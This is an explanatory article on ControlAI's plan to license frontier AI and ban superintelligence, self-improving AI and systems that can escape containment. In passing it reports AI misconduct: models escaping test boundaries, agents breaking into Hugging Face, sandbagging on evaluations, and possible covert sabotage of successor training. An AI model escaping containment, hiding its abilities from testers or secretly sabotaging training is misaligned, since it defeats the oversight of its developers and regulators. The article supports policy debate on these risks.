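# A Narrow Path: ControlAI's plan to license frontier AI, ban its most dangerous forms and stop its spread

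## What the plan proposes and the problem it addresses

A Narrow Path is a plan for preventing the development of superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans, and possibly all humans combined, across a general range of tasks. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, published the plan in October 2024. It is about 80 pages long and is meant for policymakers. It begins with laws that a country could pass on its own, then proposes international institutions to keep those laws from collapsing, and ends with a research programme for powerful AI that stays under human control. ControlAI does not oppose AI in general.

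Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024) announced the plan in *A Narrow Path*, posted on 7 October 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and executive director (episode notes to London Futurists' *A narrow path to a good future with AI*), is the plan's lead author (Wood, 2024, *The Narrow Path*). The co-authors are Tolga Bilge and Dave Kasten, who posted under the forum names Tolga and davekasten, and James Newport (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*). The announcement assumes that AI poses a risk of extinction and presents the plan as a response that would solve the problem for at least 20 years and leave a stable world behind. Someone who puts that risk close to zero therefore has little reason to accept the plan's burdens.

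### The problem as ControlAI sees it

*A Narrow Path* estimates that superintelligence could arrive within 3 to 15 years. Miotti explained this range in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. The lower end follows forecasts from people in the field, including Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The upper end covers the case in which building ever larger models stops producing gains and progress has to come from better algorithms. The range therefore summarises other people's forecasts rather than the results of a separate model. Miotti put little weight on the exact date because even five to ten years is a short time for governments to pass laws and build institutions.

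The second part of the premise is that nobody knows how to control such a system. Miotti argues first that developers cannot predict when a model will gain specific abilities. "Scaling laws", the observed relationships between the size of a training run and the performance of the resulting model, let developers predict that a larger run will yield a more powerful model, but not at what point it will write code as well as a professional or become good at persuading people. Miotti compared this to studying heat before anyone had a thermometer. Developers shape a model's behaviour largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human ratings of the model's answers serve as reward and penalty. Miotti objects that this reveals little about what goes on inside the model or how it will act in settings the training did not cover.

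Even if one company found a way to control superintelligence, its competitors could still deploy systems without that safeguard. If one country required all its companies to adopt it, companies elsewhere would not have to. Miotti concludes that no company or country can solve the problem alone, which is why the plan consists mostly of law and diplomacy.

The step from "nobody can control it" to "it will kill us" is the most contested one. Miotti told the interviewer that extinction is the default outcome of building superintelligence now, and conceded that some people are sceptical. Scholefield and colleagues, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, note that experts disagree about how likely or how near a loss of control is, though some think it could end in extinction. In an earlier report, *Taking control* (2023), Miotti cited a public statement on extinction risk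 that the heads of the three leading AI companies had signed, and an estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, of a 10 to 25% chance of catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. Such statements are evidence that well-informed people take the danger seriously, but they do not establish that extinction is the default. The case for regulation can, however, be made with much less confidence than Miotti's. *Taking control* also mentions that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a ceiling of 0.1% on the added cancer risk to people living near a reactor. Amodei's range is at least a hundred times higher, for a far worse outcome.

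### Three phases and a 20-year target

A Narrow Path has three phases. Phase 0, Safety, calls on countries to set up laws and institutions at once to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, Stability, is meant to keep those limits in place despite rivalry between states and attempts by rogue developers to evade them. It would create an international monitoring agency, the International AI Safety Commission, and a joint laboratory called GUARD. In Phase 2, Flourishing, while the limits on superintelligence remain in place, researchers would work out how to measure intelligence and how to design AI that is safe from the start. They would then build "transformative AI", by which Miotti means AI that brings very large economic and scientific gains while remaining a tool.

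The plan puts stopping superintelligence before everything else, on the premise that it could arrive in three years. At a webinar that David Wood chaired in November 2024, a participant raised the concern that if governments wait until Phase 1 to address who holds power over AI, one or two states or people might already have entrenched themselves. Robert Whitfield, who chairs the trustees of the One World Trust, replied in Wood's write-up that nothing seems to prevent the phases from overlapping, and that work on Phase 1 can certainly start before Phase 0 is complete. That seems to be a correct reading of the plan, but it only partly answers the concern, because Whitfield still put the pause before longer-term stability.

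A Narrow Path aims to keep superintelligence from being built for 20 years, a number Miotti calls a "forcing function". Policy proposals often promise to reduce a risk without saying by how much, which makes it hard to tell whether a given measure is enough. The fixed target allowed the plan to be tested by supposing that all its measures were in force and asking whether superintelligence could then really be expected to stay unbuilt for two decades. Miotti likened this to working through a mathematical proof.

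The 20-year figure rests on a looser judgement about how long it takes to build institutions. Governments would have to pass national laws, negotiate a treaty, set up new international bodies and pay for the scientific groundwork of Phase 2. Miotti thinks a fast effort could do all this in less than 20 years, but he wanted a margin because such projects usually overrun. He said that people with experience of building institutions tend to find 20 years too short. The figure is not based on an estimate of how long the science of controlling AI will take, and no such estimate exists. If the science takes 40 years, governments will have to extend the limits, since the principle, as the interviewer put it, is that superintelligence should wait for as long as the problems remain unsolved.

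### Four conditions and six policies

For Phase 0 to succeed, the authors hold that four conditions must be met:

- No AI improves other AI, a rule that covers only "found systems", ControlAI's term for AI that comes out of mathematical optimization and that no human wrote.
- No AI can break out of the virtual or physical environment in which its developer runs it.
- No AI is "unbounded", which means that its developer can say before deployment what it will and will not be able to do.
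- No AI exceeds a set limit on general intelligence.

The first two conditions protect all the other rules. Limiting a system's abilities does little if the system can raise them itself, and restricting what it may reach does little if it can leave the place where the restriction applies. Miotti compared this to a prisoner who can open the cell door. The third condition matters because a regulator cannot judge whether a system is safe without some idea of the full extent of its abilities.

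Six policies turn the conditions into law:

1. A ban on developing superintelligence.
2. A ban on AI that improves other AI.
3. A ban on AI that can break out of its environment.
4. A duty on developers to give a safety justification before deployment, that is, evidence that a system lacks forbidden capabilities or will not use them.
5. A licensing system for advanced AI and for the computing power behind it.
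6. An international treaty that commits countries to common limits.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a later policy brief, proposes making a national regulator responsible for the plan's domestic measures. The prohibitions would apply even to models too small to need a licence. The regulator could withdraw a developer's licences, delete its systems and pursue it under criminal law.

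ControlAI's documents differ on what counts as superintelligence. The brief would forbid AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, the group's later campaign to win over lawmakers, defines superintelligence as systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. A model that beat any individual at nearly every task but fell well short of humanity as a whole would be forbidden under the brief, yet would not meet the later definition.

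The 20-year target is also specific enough for critics to test. A project page in Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research* describes how Gideon Daniel Giftson T looked for weaknesses in each of the six policies in June 2025. Giftson found vague definitions, technically unsound rules on capabilities and too few incentives for states to sign the treaty. Giftson's proposed fixes included oversight that starts with chip manufacturing, and a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up. Giftson concluded that even these changes could not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

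### Compute and weights

A limit on general intelligence needs something measurable. Miotti admits that no measure of intelligence exists, so the plan relies on computing power, or "compute". A modern AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, its weights. During training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the model, compares the output with the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of such operations per second. A cluster that sustains 10^18 FLOP/s would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, for a training run of 10^24 FLOP.

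Compute can serve as a proxy for capability because models that take more compute to train tend to be more capable. It is also easier to regulate than algorithms and data, which are easy to copy and hard to see. Large-scale training needs expensive chips in big data centres, and only a few companies make those chips. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and colleagues also considered measuring the number of weights in a model, which rises and falls with training compute, but preferred compute because a regulator can monitor it more easily. Miotti and colleagues seem to have been more hopeful about measuring the amount and quality of training data, which they left to future work.

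Still, compute is only a proxy for capability, and Miotti gave two examples of how it can mislead. Researchers learned to divide a fixed amount of compute better between model size and the amount of training data, and performance jumped with no increase in compute. And OpenAI's o1 model, released in September 2024, gained much of its ability from extra computation while answering questions, which a count of training compute leaves out. A fixed threshold grows weaker every year as developers learn to get more out of the same number of operations. Miotti concluded that policy needs several layers of defence, and the bans on particular capabilities supply some of them.

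Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, but anyone with a copy of its weights can run and alter it, and the weights are very easy to copy. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them as "open-weight" models. Miotti prefers this term to "open source" because most such releases leave out some of what an outsider would need to rebuild the model. Regulators can apply a rule on compute before and during training, while the developer still depends on a large and visible facility. Once the weights are published, there is no single facility to inspect.

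### Forerunners from 2023

Much of the plan grew out of proposals Miotti had worked on a year earlier. *Taking control*, which Scholefield and colleagues credit to Miotti and Akash Wasil, appeared shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. It divided AI development into three tiers by training compute. Developers could carry on as usual below a "danger threshold". Between that and a higher "moratorium threshold", they would have to convince a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Only one international institution could build AI systems above the moratorium threshold, initially set at 10^24 FLOP, or roughly the size of ChatGPT according to the report.

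In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) described that institution as a single, highly secure laboratory that would have a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI and whose member states would share the benefits. They also used the word "unbounded" for models whose limits nobody can be sure of, and warned that a compute threshold would have to fall as algorithms improved.

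*A Narrow Path* clearly resembles *Taking control*. It turns the tiers into licences and the international laboratory into GUARD. *Taking control* placed the burden of proof on developers, in deliberate contrast to AI companies' voluntary safety policies, and this became the safety justification in *A Narrow Path*. *Taking control* also proposed a "kill switch", a tested procedure that would let a government quickly halt a training run or withdraw a deployed model.

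The 2023 proposals relied mainly on a cap on training runs and gave bans on self-improvement and escape no comparable role. *A Narrow Path* relies less on limiting compute and also addresses more of the politics. Hausenloy and colleagues openly set aside the question of whether a moratorium was feasible. *Taking control* set a timetable under which most major AI powers would have signed a treaty within 12 months of the summit, but that period ended in November 2024 with no treaty in sight.

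### What the plan leaves alone

ControlAI says it opposes superintelligence and not AI, and its plan would keep narrow systems legal. Miotti's examples are a network that looks for cancer in medical images and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins. AlphaFold is far better than humans at its task, but its developers can say with confidence that it will produce protein structures and nothing else, so it meets the condition on bounded systems. Using AI to design computer chips would also stay legal. Miotti expects that, even without superintelligence, AI would automate the vast majority of labour at current rates and would transform work and education within five to ten years.

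General-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT are a harder case. They are not superintelligent by ControlAI's definition, and *A Narrow Path* does not propose to abolish them. But they are found systems, and their developers keep discovering new abilities in them long after release. Miotti believes developers could in principle set reliable bounds on a general system, but he acknowledged in the Future of Life Institute interview that nobody has done it. How far the plan reaches beyond superintelligence therefore depends on how much evidence a regulator would accept. If developers only had to show that a chatbot will not help make biological weapons, many products could stay on the market. A regulator that required a full account of what a model can do would have to refuse every general-purpose model that existed when ControlAI published the plan.

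## Banning AI that improves other AI

A Narrow Path would forbid developers from using general-purpose models to build the next ones, as they do now. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that no safety regime can work without this ban, since a model that can raise its own abilities will soon exceed the limit under which a regulator approved it. Miotti also fears an "intelligence explosion", in which each model helps build a more capable one. If this happens at machine speed, people have very little chance of following the changes.

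Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, offers some evidence for the concern about speed. It is about "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic had not reached that point, but its Claude models were already producing code faster than staff could review it, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Anthropic also warns that the rare cases of misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control.

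Miotti goes too far, though, in saying that self-improvement would nullify any other defence. Better algorithms do not produce chips or electricity. Anthropic expects that even if research were fully automated, the pace of progress would depend on available computing power and how efficiently AI systems use it. A government that controls the data centres could still shut them down. Self-improvement would, however, weaken the plan's compute thresholds faster than human research does. One reader of the plan thought its main weakness was that monitoring large data centres does little to block progress in algorithms. The ban addresses that problem more directly than any other part of Phase 0.

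### Found systems and the sorted cases

The condition reads "No AIs improving other AIs". Taken literally, it would outlaw machine learning, since the procedure that trains a model is a program that improves an AI. Miotti wanted a "surgical" rule that would stop the most dangerous practices and leave ordinary software alone, so A Narrow Path coined the term "found systems". ChatGPT is a found system because mathematical optimization set its weights, while a chess program whose rules a programmer typed in is not.

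The ban applies only where a found system improves another found system. People may go on improving AI themselves, and they may use hand-written programs to do it. Companies would need protocols to prevent the forbidden kind of improvement, and would have to teach their employees that it is very dangerous. In the interview, Miotti sorted five cases:

| Case | Status under the ban |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 considerably helps to develop GPT-5 | Forbidden |
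| An AI transcribes and reviews a meeting of AI developers | Allowed |
| Nvidia uses AI to design chips | Not covered |
| People use hand-written code to optimize other hand-written code | Allowed |
| An OpenAI researcher has a language model write code, then uses the code to improve OpenAI's systems | Left to the courts |

The first and last cases are hard to tell apart. If GPT-4 had helped considerably with GPT-5, it would have done so largely through thousands of sessions like the researcher's. The cases differ in the amount of help, and "considerably" doesn't specify an amount. Miotti accepted that they lie on a spectrum, with the danger growing as developers delegate more of the work to a machine they do not understand. Courts can settle such cases, but they do it slowly and after the fact, which is poorly suited to a danger that comes from how fast AI could improve.

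The ban doesn't cover chip design because a chip is not a found system, although a better chip speeds up every later training run. The exemption is defensible, since chips are physical goods that take time to make and can be counted by a regulator. Training code is a harder case. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it tests how much the model can speed up code that trains a small AI without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic cautions that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so real training runs are unlikely to speed up by as much.

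Speeding up the code used to train found systems is surely part of what Miotti means by helping to develop the next model. A statute would have to say so explicitly, because on a narrow reading a model that does this has improved only ordinary software, not a found system. The statute would also have to deal with distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. That looks like a clear case of one found system improving another.

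### Who was right about the definition

Commenters on the announcement by Miotti and colleagues argued about this condition. One reader thought it did not belong in the plan because it addressed few dangers that the rest of the plan did not cover, or addressed them ineffectively, and would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. This reader preferred a less burdensome plan that kept the other three conditions and relied more on reacting to dangers as they appeared.

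ControlAI asked a reader who had found the condition too onerous whether they still thought so after reading the policy that enforces it. It said the policy applies only to found systems, so it affects a very small part of all AI activity and leaves most innocuous software alone. Another reader asked whether the definition covers nearly all useful AI systems, including ChatGPT, since they all run on weights found by optimization. If so, the reader said, the rule was still fairly onerous.

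The last reader is right about the definition. Found systems may be a small share of the world's software, but they include almost everything that people meant by AI in 2024. Using one would not in itself be an offence, though. Someone who asks ChatGPT to draft a letter or fix a shop's website is not improving an AI, so they would notice no change. A Narrow Path is therefore right that most activity would go on as before, but mainly because the ban covers only one use of found systems rather than because such systems are rare.

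The definition barely narrows the ban for AI developers, because both their tools and their products are found systems, so the first reader's dilemma applies to them. Banning coding assistants would disrupt how every large AI company works, but exempting them would let a company do much of what the ban is meant to prevent over many sessions. The same reader's claim that the condition adds little safety now looks weaker, because AI accounts for a measurable part of the progress that makes compute thresholds less effective.

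### What the ban would stop in late 2026

When the plan came out, a government could still have presented the ban mainly as a precaution, although Miotti already knew of exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they were using their current systems to speed up the engineers working on future ones. Miotti also recalled Sam Altman saying that recursive self-improvement was so dangerous that OpenAI would never do it. By April 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon had all published safety policies that covered risks from autonomous AI improvement, according to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025). An OpenAI blog post on the subject in December 2025 was considerably milder than the remark Miotti recalled. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) summarises the post as describing something potentially dangerous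 if researchers do not share information about it.

Anthropic has published the most detail about its own practice. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity more than quality.

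Claude also does some of the research. In April 2026 Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

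AI is still weak at choosing what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone down a wrong track and asked models for a better next step. A Claude model that could see how each session had ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's in 64% of cases. On another 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. So AI was not yet directing its own development in the first half of 2026. But AI need only "considerably help" to fall under the ban, and Claude was doing that at Anthropic by any ordinary use of the words.

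Less is publicly known about OpenAI. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed a sharp rise in its AI spending per researcher in late July 2026, and guessed that staff had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

The best estimate of how much all this speeds up research comes from METR, an outside nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought 1.3 or 3 times also possible, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

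The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from these figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) They stress that this is much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. Their forecast deserves some caution, because they published it in a hurry and, less than three months earlier, the chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November was below 4% under even their most aggressive model.

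By the same numbers, removing AI's contribution would cut Anthropic's progress by roughly 40%, from about 2 times the historical rate to about 1.2 times. This assumes that its engineers could go back to working without AI, which is doubtful when one employee had written no code for about five months. The ban would still leave Anthropic moving at least as fast as it did in 2024, so it could not keep superintelligence away for 20 years without the plan's other limits. Its main effect would be to keep the speedup from compounding over the next few years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further.

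A government that adopted the ban now would therefore be ordering companies to give up their main way of working and should expect them to resist. Anthropic does say it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and it expects it would join a pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. But it warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only lets the least cautious developers catch up. A Narrow Path calls for countries to pass the ban immediately and build the international agency afterwards, so a country that goes first would be asking its companies to accept that risk.

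Others have proposed less disruptive measures. Willison quotes a rule from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard that would bar the laboratory with the best model from using it for frontier research but let everyone else do so. The frontier could still advance under this rule, though Howard reasons that by definition it could not. The second-placed laboratory could use the best model to build a better one, and the ban would then pass to the new leader, leaving the old one free to start again. The rule might well prevent one company from pulling far ahead, which was Howard's other aim.

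The think tank IFP has published 23 policy ideas on automated AI research, which Import AI (2026) summarised in August. Some would steer computing power and talent away from research and towards running existing models and finding new uses for them. Others would fund work that makes automated research safer or society more resilient. These measures don't require anyone to define a breach, but they leave companies free to automate as much research as they like.

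### Detecting a breach

Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's Jack Clark, argued in March that people can hope to govern recursive self-improvement only if they can measure it. METR's stay at Anthropic is the closest anyone has come to the inspection that a ban would need. It went about as well as a voluntary inspection could. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. They took no payment, but Anthropic let them use its models for free for the work.

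They still could not settle on a number for how much faster models were improving. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of model capability. It showed Anthropic's models improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. If the figure were 1.1, a company could plausibly argue in court that little had changed. The index also does not show why scores rise, and METR said explicitly that its 80% share for AI was a guess.

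The effect on individual engineers has also been hard to measure. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project collected estimates of how much AI speeds up coding. An earlier METR study had found a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, though METR believed these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's survey of its own staff found an average of 4 times. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, settled on 2 times. An inspector could use this evidence to report that AI made programmers anywhere from 4% to 300% faster.

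Companies also have a stake in what the number is. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report. Its central estimate there was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

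METR also examined the early warning threshold that Anthropic had set itself for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If a company and a friendly outside reviewer cannot agree on whether the company has crossed its own threshold, a prosecutor will struggle to apply the word "considerably".

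The public cannot check who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. A regulator with legal powers could demand that evidence and keep it confidential, but would still find, as METR did, that much of it has several plausible interpretations.

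Testing the models instead of the company is also getting harder. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

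A rule about conduct would be easier for inspectors to check. The law could forbid any output of a found system from entering the code, data or settings of a training run for another found system. Inspectors could sample the codebase and the records of AI sessions without having to estimate a speedup. Anthropic already tracks which merged lines Claude wrote, though it admits the tracking has gaps. Such a rule would be much stricter than Miotti's, since it would forbid using AI to correct a typo as well as to redesign a training method. An engineer could easily evade it on a small scale by reading a model's suggestion on one screen and typing it in on another. But the most important practice for the ban to stop is the use of thousands of agents to work on training code around the clock, which would be hard to hide.

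### Whether AIs would want to improve themselves

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026), Peter Salib doubts that AIs would choose to improve themselves. He argues that people have reason to fear AI more capable than themselves, because it may have other goals and they may be unable to stop it from pursuing them. An AI considering whether to build a more capable system would have much the same reasons for fear, even if that system were an improved version of itself. He concludes that self-improvement is less likely than most models of AI risk assume, and that regulators should put more of their effort into other risks.

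The argument depends on whether an AI could give its successor its own goals. If it could, building the successor would be much less risky for it. People do not know how to do this reliably, but an AI skilled enough to improve itself might find out.

Even if Salib is right, the argument removes only part of the case for the ban, because the ban also covers improvement that people direct. At Anthropic, people set the goals and Claude does much of the work, so whether Claude would have started the project by itself doesn't affect how fast the next model arrives. A reluctant AI would slow that process only if it refused to help or deliberately did the work badly. Open refusal might be welcome, and Anthropic mentions the possibility that models would be wise enough to halt development themselves. Covert resistance would be dangerous in its own right, because a model that feared its successor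 would have a motive to sabotage the successor's training or give it the model's own goals, while its developers believed they were still in charge.

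## Banning systems that can escape or whose abilities cannot be bounded

A Narrow Path would ban systems that can break out of their environment, because a model that left its developer's machines could evade the ban on AI improving other AI by continuing where no inspector would look. It would also ban "unbounded" systems, whose developers cannot say before deployment what they will and will not be able to do. Inspectors could check compliance with much of the escape ban using today's methods, but nobody has yet produced the evidence that the ban on unbounded systems would require for a general-purpose model.

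### What counts as an escape

ControlAI's brief on a national regulator would ban AI systems that can escape their designated environments. It would also forbid AI systems to access outside systems or networks, "even with authorisation", if the regulator considers the degree or scope of that access unsafe.

This clause could affect ordinary products. Gus Docker, who interviewed Miotti for the Future of Life Institute, wondered whether an assistant with access to someone's email and calendar might buy itself more computing power. He also imagined a trading model that goes beyond what its hedge fund expected. Neither system would need to break through any security, because its owner would already have given it access. The regulator would have to decide how much access is too much, and the brief contains no measure for that.

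ControlAI's general brief also says that AI systems "must not be able to escape", while its UK brief says that they "must not escape". A developer would break the UK rule if a model escaped, but would break the general rule if the model merely could. The general version fits the plan better, since an escape may be impossible to undo. It is harder to apply, though, because whether a model can escape depends on its environment as well as its abilities. Miotti expects developers to make use of this by building environments that their models cannot leave. The regulator would then have to approve a model together with its environment, and reassess them whenever either changed.

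Miotti puts the burden on the company to show that it isn't deliberately building models that can break out. A company that finds this ability in a model must remove or constrain it, and if it can do neither, the model should not exist. People will always argue about whether an incident was an escape, so Miotti wants outside inspectors to decide. His example is OpenAI's o1 model, which got past one of the boundaries around it in a 2024 security test but did not leave the server. In July 2026, according to an investigation METR published in August, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

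Docker suggests that companies have their own reasons to prevent escapes. Miotti agrees that escapes are against their interests, but thinks they face a trade-off. A model with wider access can solve more of its owner's problems, so widening its access seems profitable in the short term. Miotti also points out that everyone has an incentive not to go extinct, yet companies that acknowledge the risk are building the technology anyway. Even well-meaning companies face pressure from competitors and can have accidents. Miotti sees a strong case for liability, which would make developers pay for the harm they cause, but also wants binding conditions.

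The Hugging Face break-in suggests another reason for a ban. Part of the harm fell on a company that had no say in how OpenAI ran its evaluation, and a developer that bears only some of the harm from an escape will tend to spend too little on preventing one. Liability can correct this when a court can put a price on the damage and the developer can pay it. Neither would be possible after the disasters that A Narrow Path is meant to prevent.

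Companies respond to such incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Its frontier training now runs with no live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An inspector enforcing the escape ban would probably ask for similar measures. But OpenAI took these steps after its models had escaped containment, and they don't bind any other developer.

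### Bridges, power plants and language models

Miotti takes the idea of a bounded system from engineering. Before a bridge is built, engineers can calculate how many cars it will carry without collapsing. The designers of a nuclear power plant work out in advance how it could fail and how large its safety margins are. AI developers cannot do this, and may still be finding out what a model can do a year after testing it.

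The analogy supports a narrower duty than it first seems to. A bridge engineer has to show that a bridge will withstand particular loads, not list everything that could happen on it. In practice Miotti asks for something similar, which is evidence about each dangerous or illegal capability, such as helping to develop biological weapons or revealing classified information about nuclear weapons. But the engineer has a theory that connects the design to the load, and AI developers have nothing comparable. A Narrow Path leaves developing that science to its Phase 2.

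Miotti's examples show how a system's abilities can be bounded. One is a convolutional neural network, a type of model often used for images, that looks for cancer in scans. It was trained only on pictures of cancer, can output only text, and isn't connected to anything that executes code, so its developer can be confident that it won't hack other systems or improve itself. AlphaFold is far more powerful, but its narrow output also limits what it can do. Miotti accepts that AlphaFold's developer may not be 100% certain of that limit, and says a very confident estimate would be enough, especially if nobody connects AlphaFold to other tools.

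A bounded system can still cause harm. AlphaFold's developers know that it predicts protein structures, but they don't know what people will do with a particular one. The regulator would have to consider misuse separately.

Miotti's third example is a general language model whose developer guarantees that its training data contained no chemistry. Such a model can output any text, so any useful limit on its abilities has to come from the data. Miotti would also require the developer to show that the model had not worked out chemistry indirectly from learning English, but he would ask for no further proof.

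Neither part is easy to show. Chemistry turns up in recipes, crime novels and news reports, and models can learn a subject from scraps. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that researchers got basic French out of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, even though its training documents were in English and only occasionally contained a few words of French. A developer who removed every chemistry textbook could easily still end up with a model that knew some chemistry.

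### The safety justification, step by step

A Narrow Path would require developers to submit a safety justification. ControlAI's briefs call this a "safety case", a term used in other high-risk industries. The UK Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment (cited in World Economic Forum, 2025). Evidence that a chatbot is safe would therefore not cover the same model once it can browse the web and run programs.

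ControlAI does not set out the whole procedure, but its briefs and the standard method for safety cases, which *The AI regulator's toolbox* summarises, fit together roughly as follows:

1. The regulator's AI Safety Board decides which capabilities are of concern, with advice from a scientific group.
2. The developer describes the system and its intended use, and lists the outcomes that would be unacceptable.
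3. The developer divides the system into parts, assesses the risk from each part and from the ways they interact, and argues that none of the unacceptable outcomes is likely.
4. An outside team may submit a "risk case" that argues against the developer.
5. The regulator weighs the two and decides. The board can still order a shutdown later.

ControlAI's statements are not entirely clear about when a developer must make its safety case. In the interview, Miotti described what a developer should be able to say before deployment, but under the briefs nobody should develop or deploy a system without a safety case. The stricter timing makes more sense for escapes, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being evaluated, and a safety case due only at public release would have come too late. Before training, though, there is no model to test, so a developer could submit only its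 security arrangements, its plans and a description of its data.

A developer could argue that a system lacks a dangerous capability or that it has the capability but won't use it. *Safety Cases* (2024) distinguishes four kinds of safety argument, the first being that the system is unable to cause the harm. ControlAI's general brief requires only a robust argument that the AI "won't use the capabilities of concern". This argument is weaker but easier to make, because the developer can point to monitoring or to training that makes the model refuse. Accepting it also conflicts with the general wording of the escape ban, since a model that could escape but very probably won't would satisfy the rule on unbounded systems and still be illegal under the ban.

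The briefs also don't state how sure the regulator has to be. *Affirmative safety* (2024) argues that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that they keep risks below acceptable thresholds, which at least implies a number. One method *Safety Cases* suggests is for developers to attach a probability to each claim and combine these into an overall estimate of risk. Engineers could base most of these probabilities for a bridge on long experience with steel and concrete, but many of the probabilities for a new AI model would be guesses.

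### Showing that a general model lacks an ability

Testers can prove that a model has an ability by getting the model to use it once. If the model fails, they learn only that their own attempts did not work. Someone else might succeed with a better prompt or a little extra training. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* adds that some dangerous capabilities may not become apparent until a system is operating in the real world. Models might also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test. Giftson's critique of the plan pointed out this problem, according to a reviewer's comment reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*. Sandbagging is a particular problem for the escape ban, because a model that can plan an escape may also be able to hide that ability.

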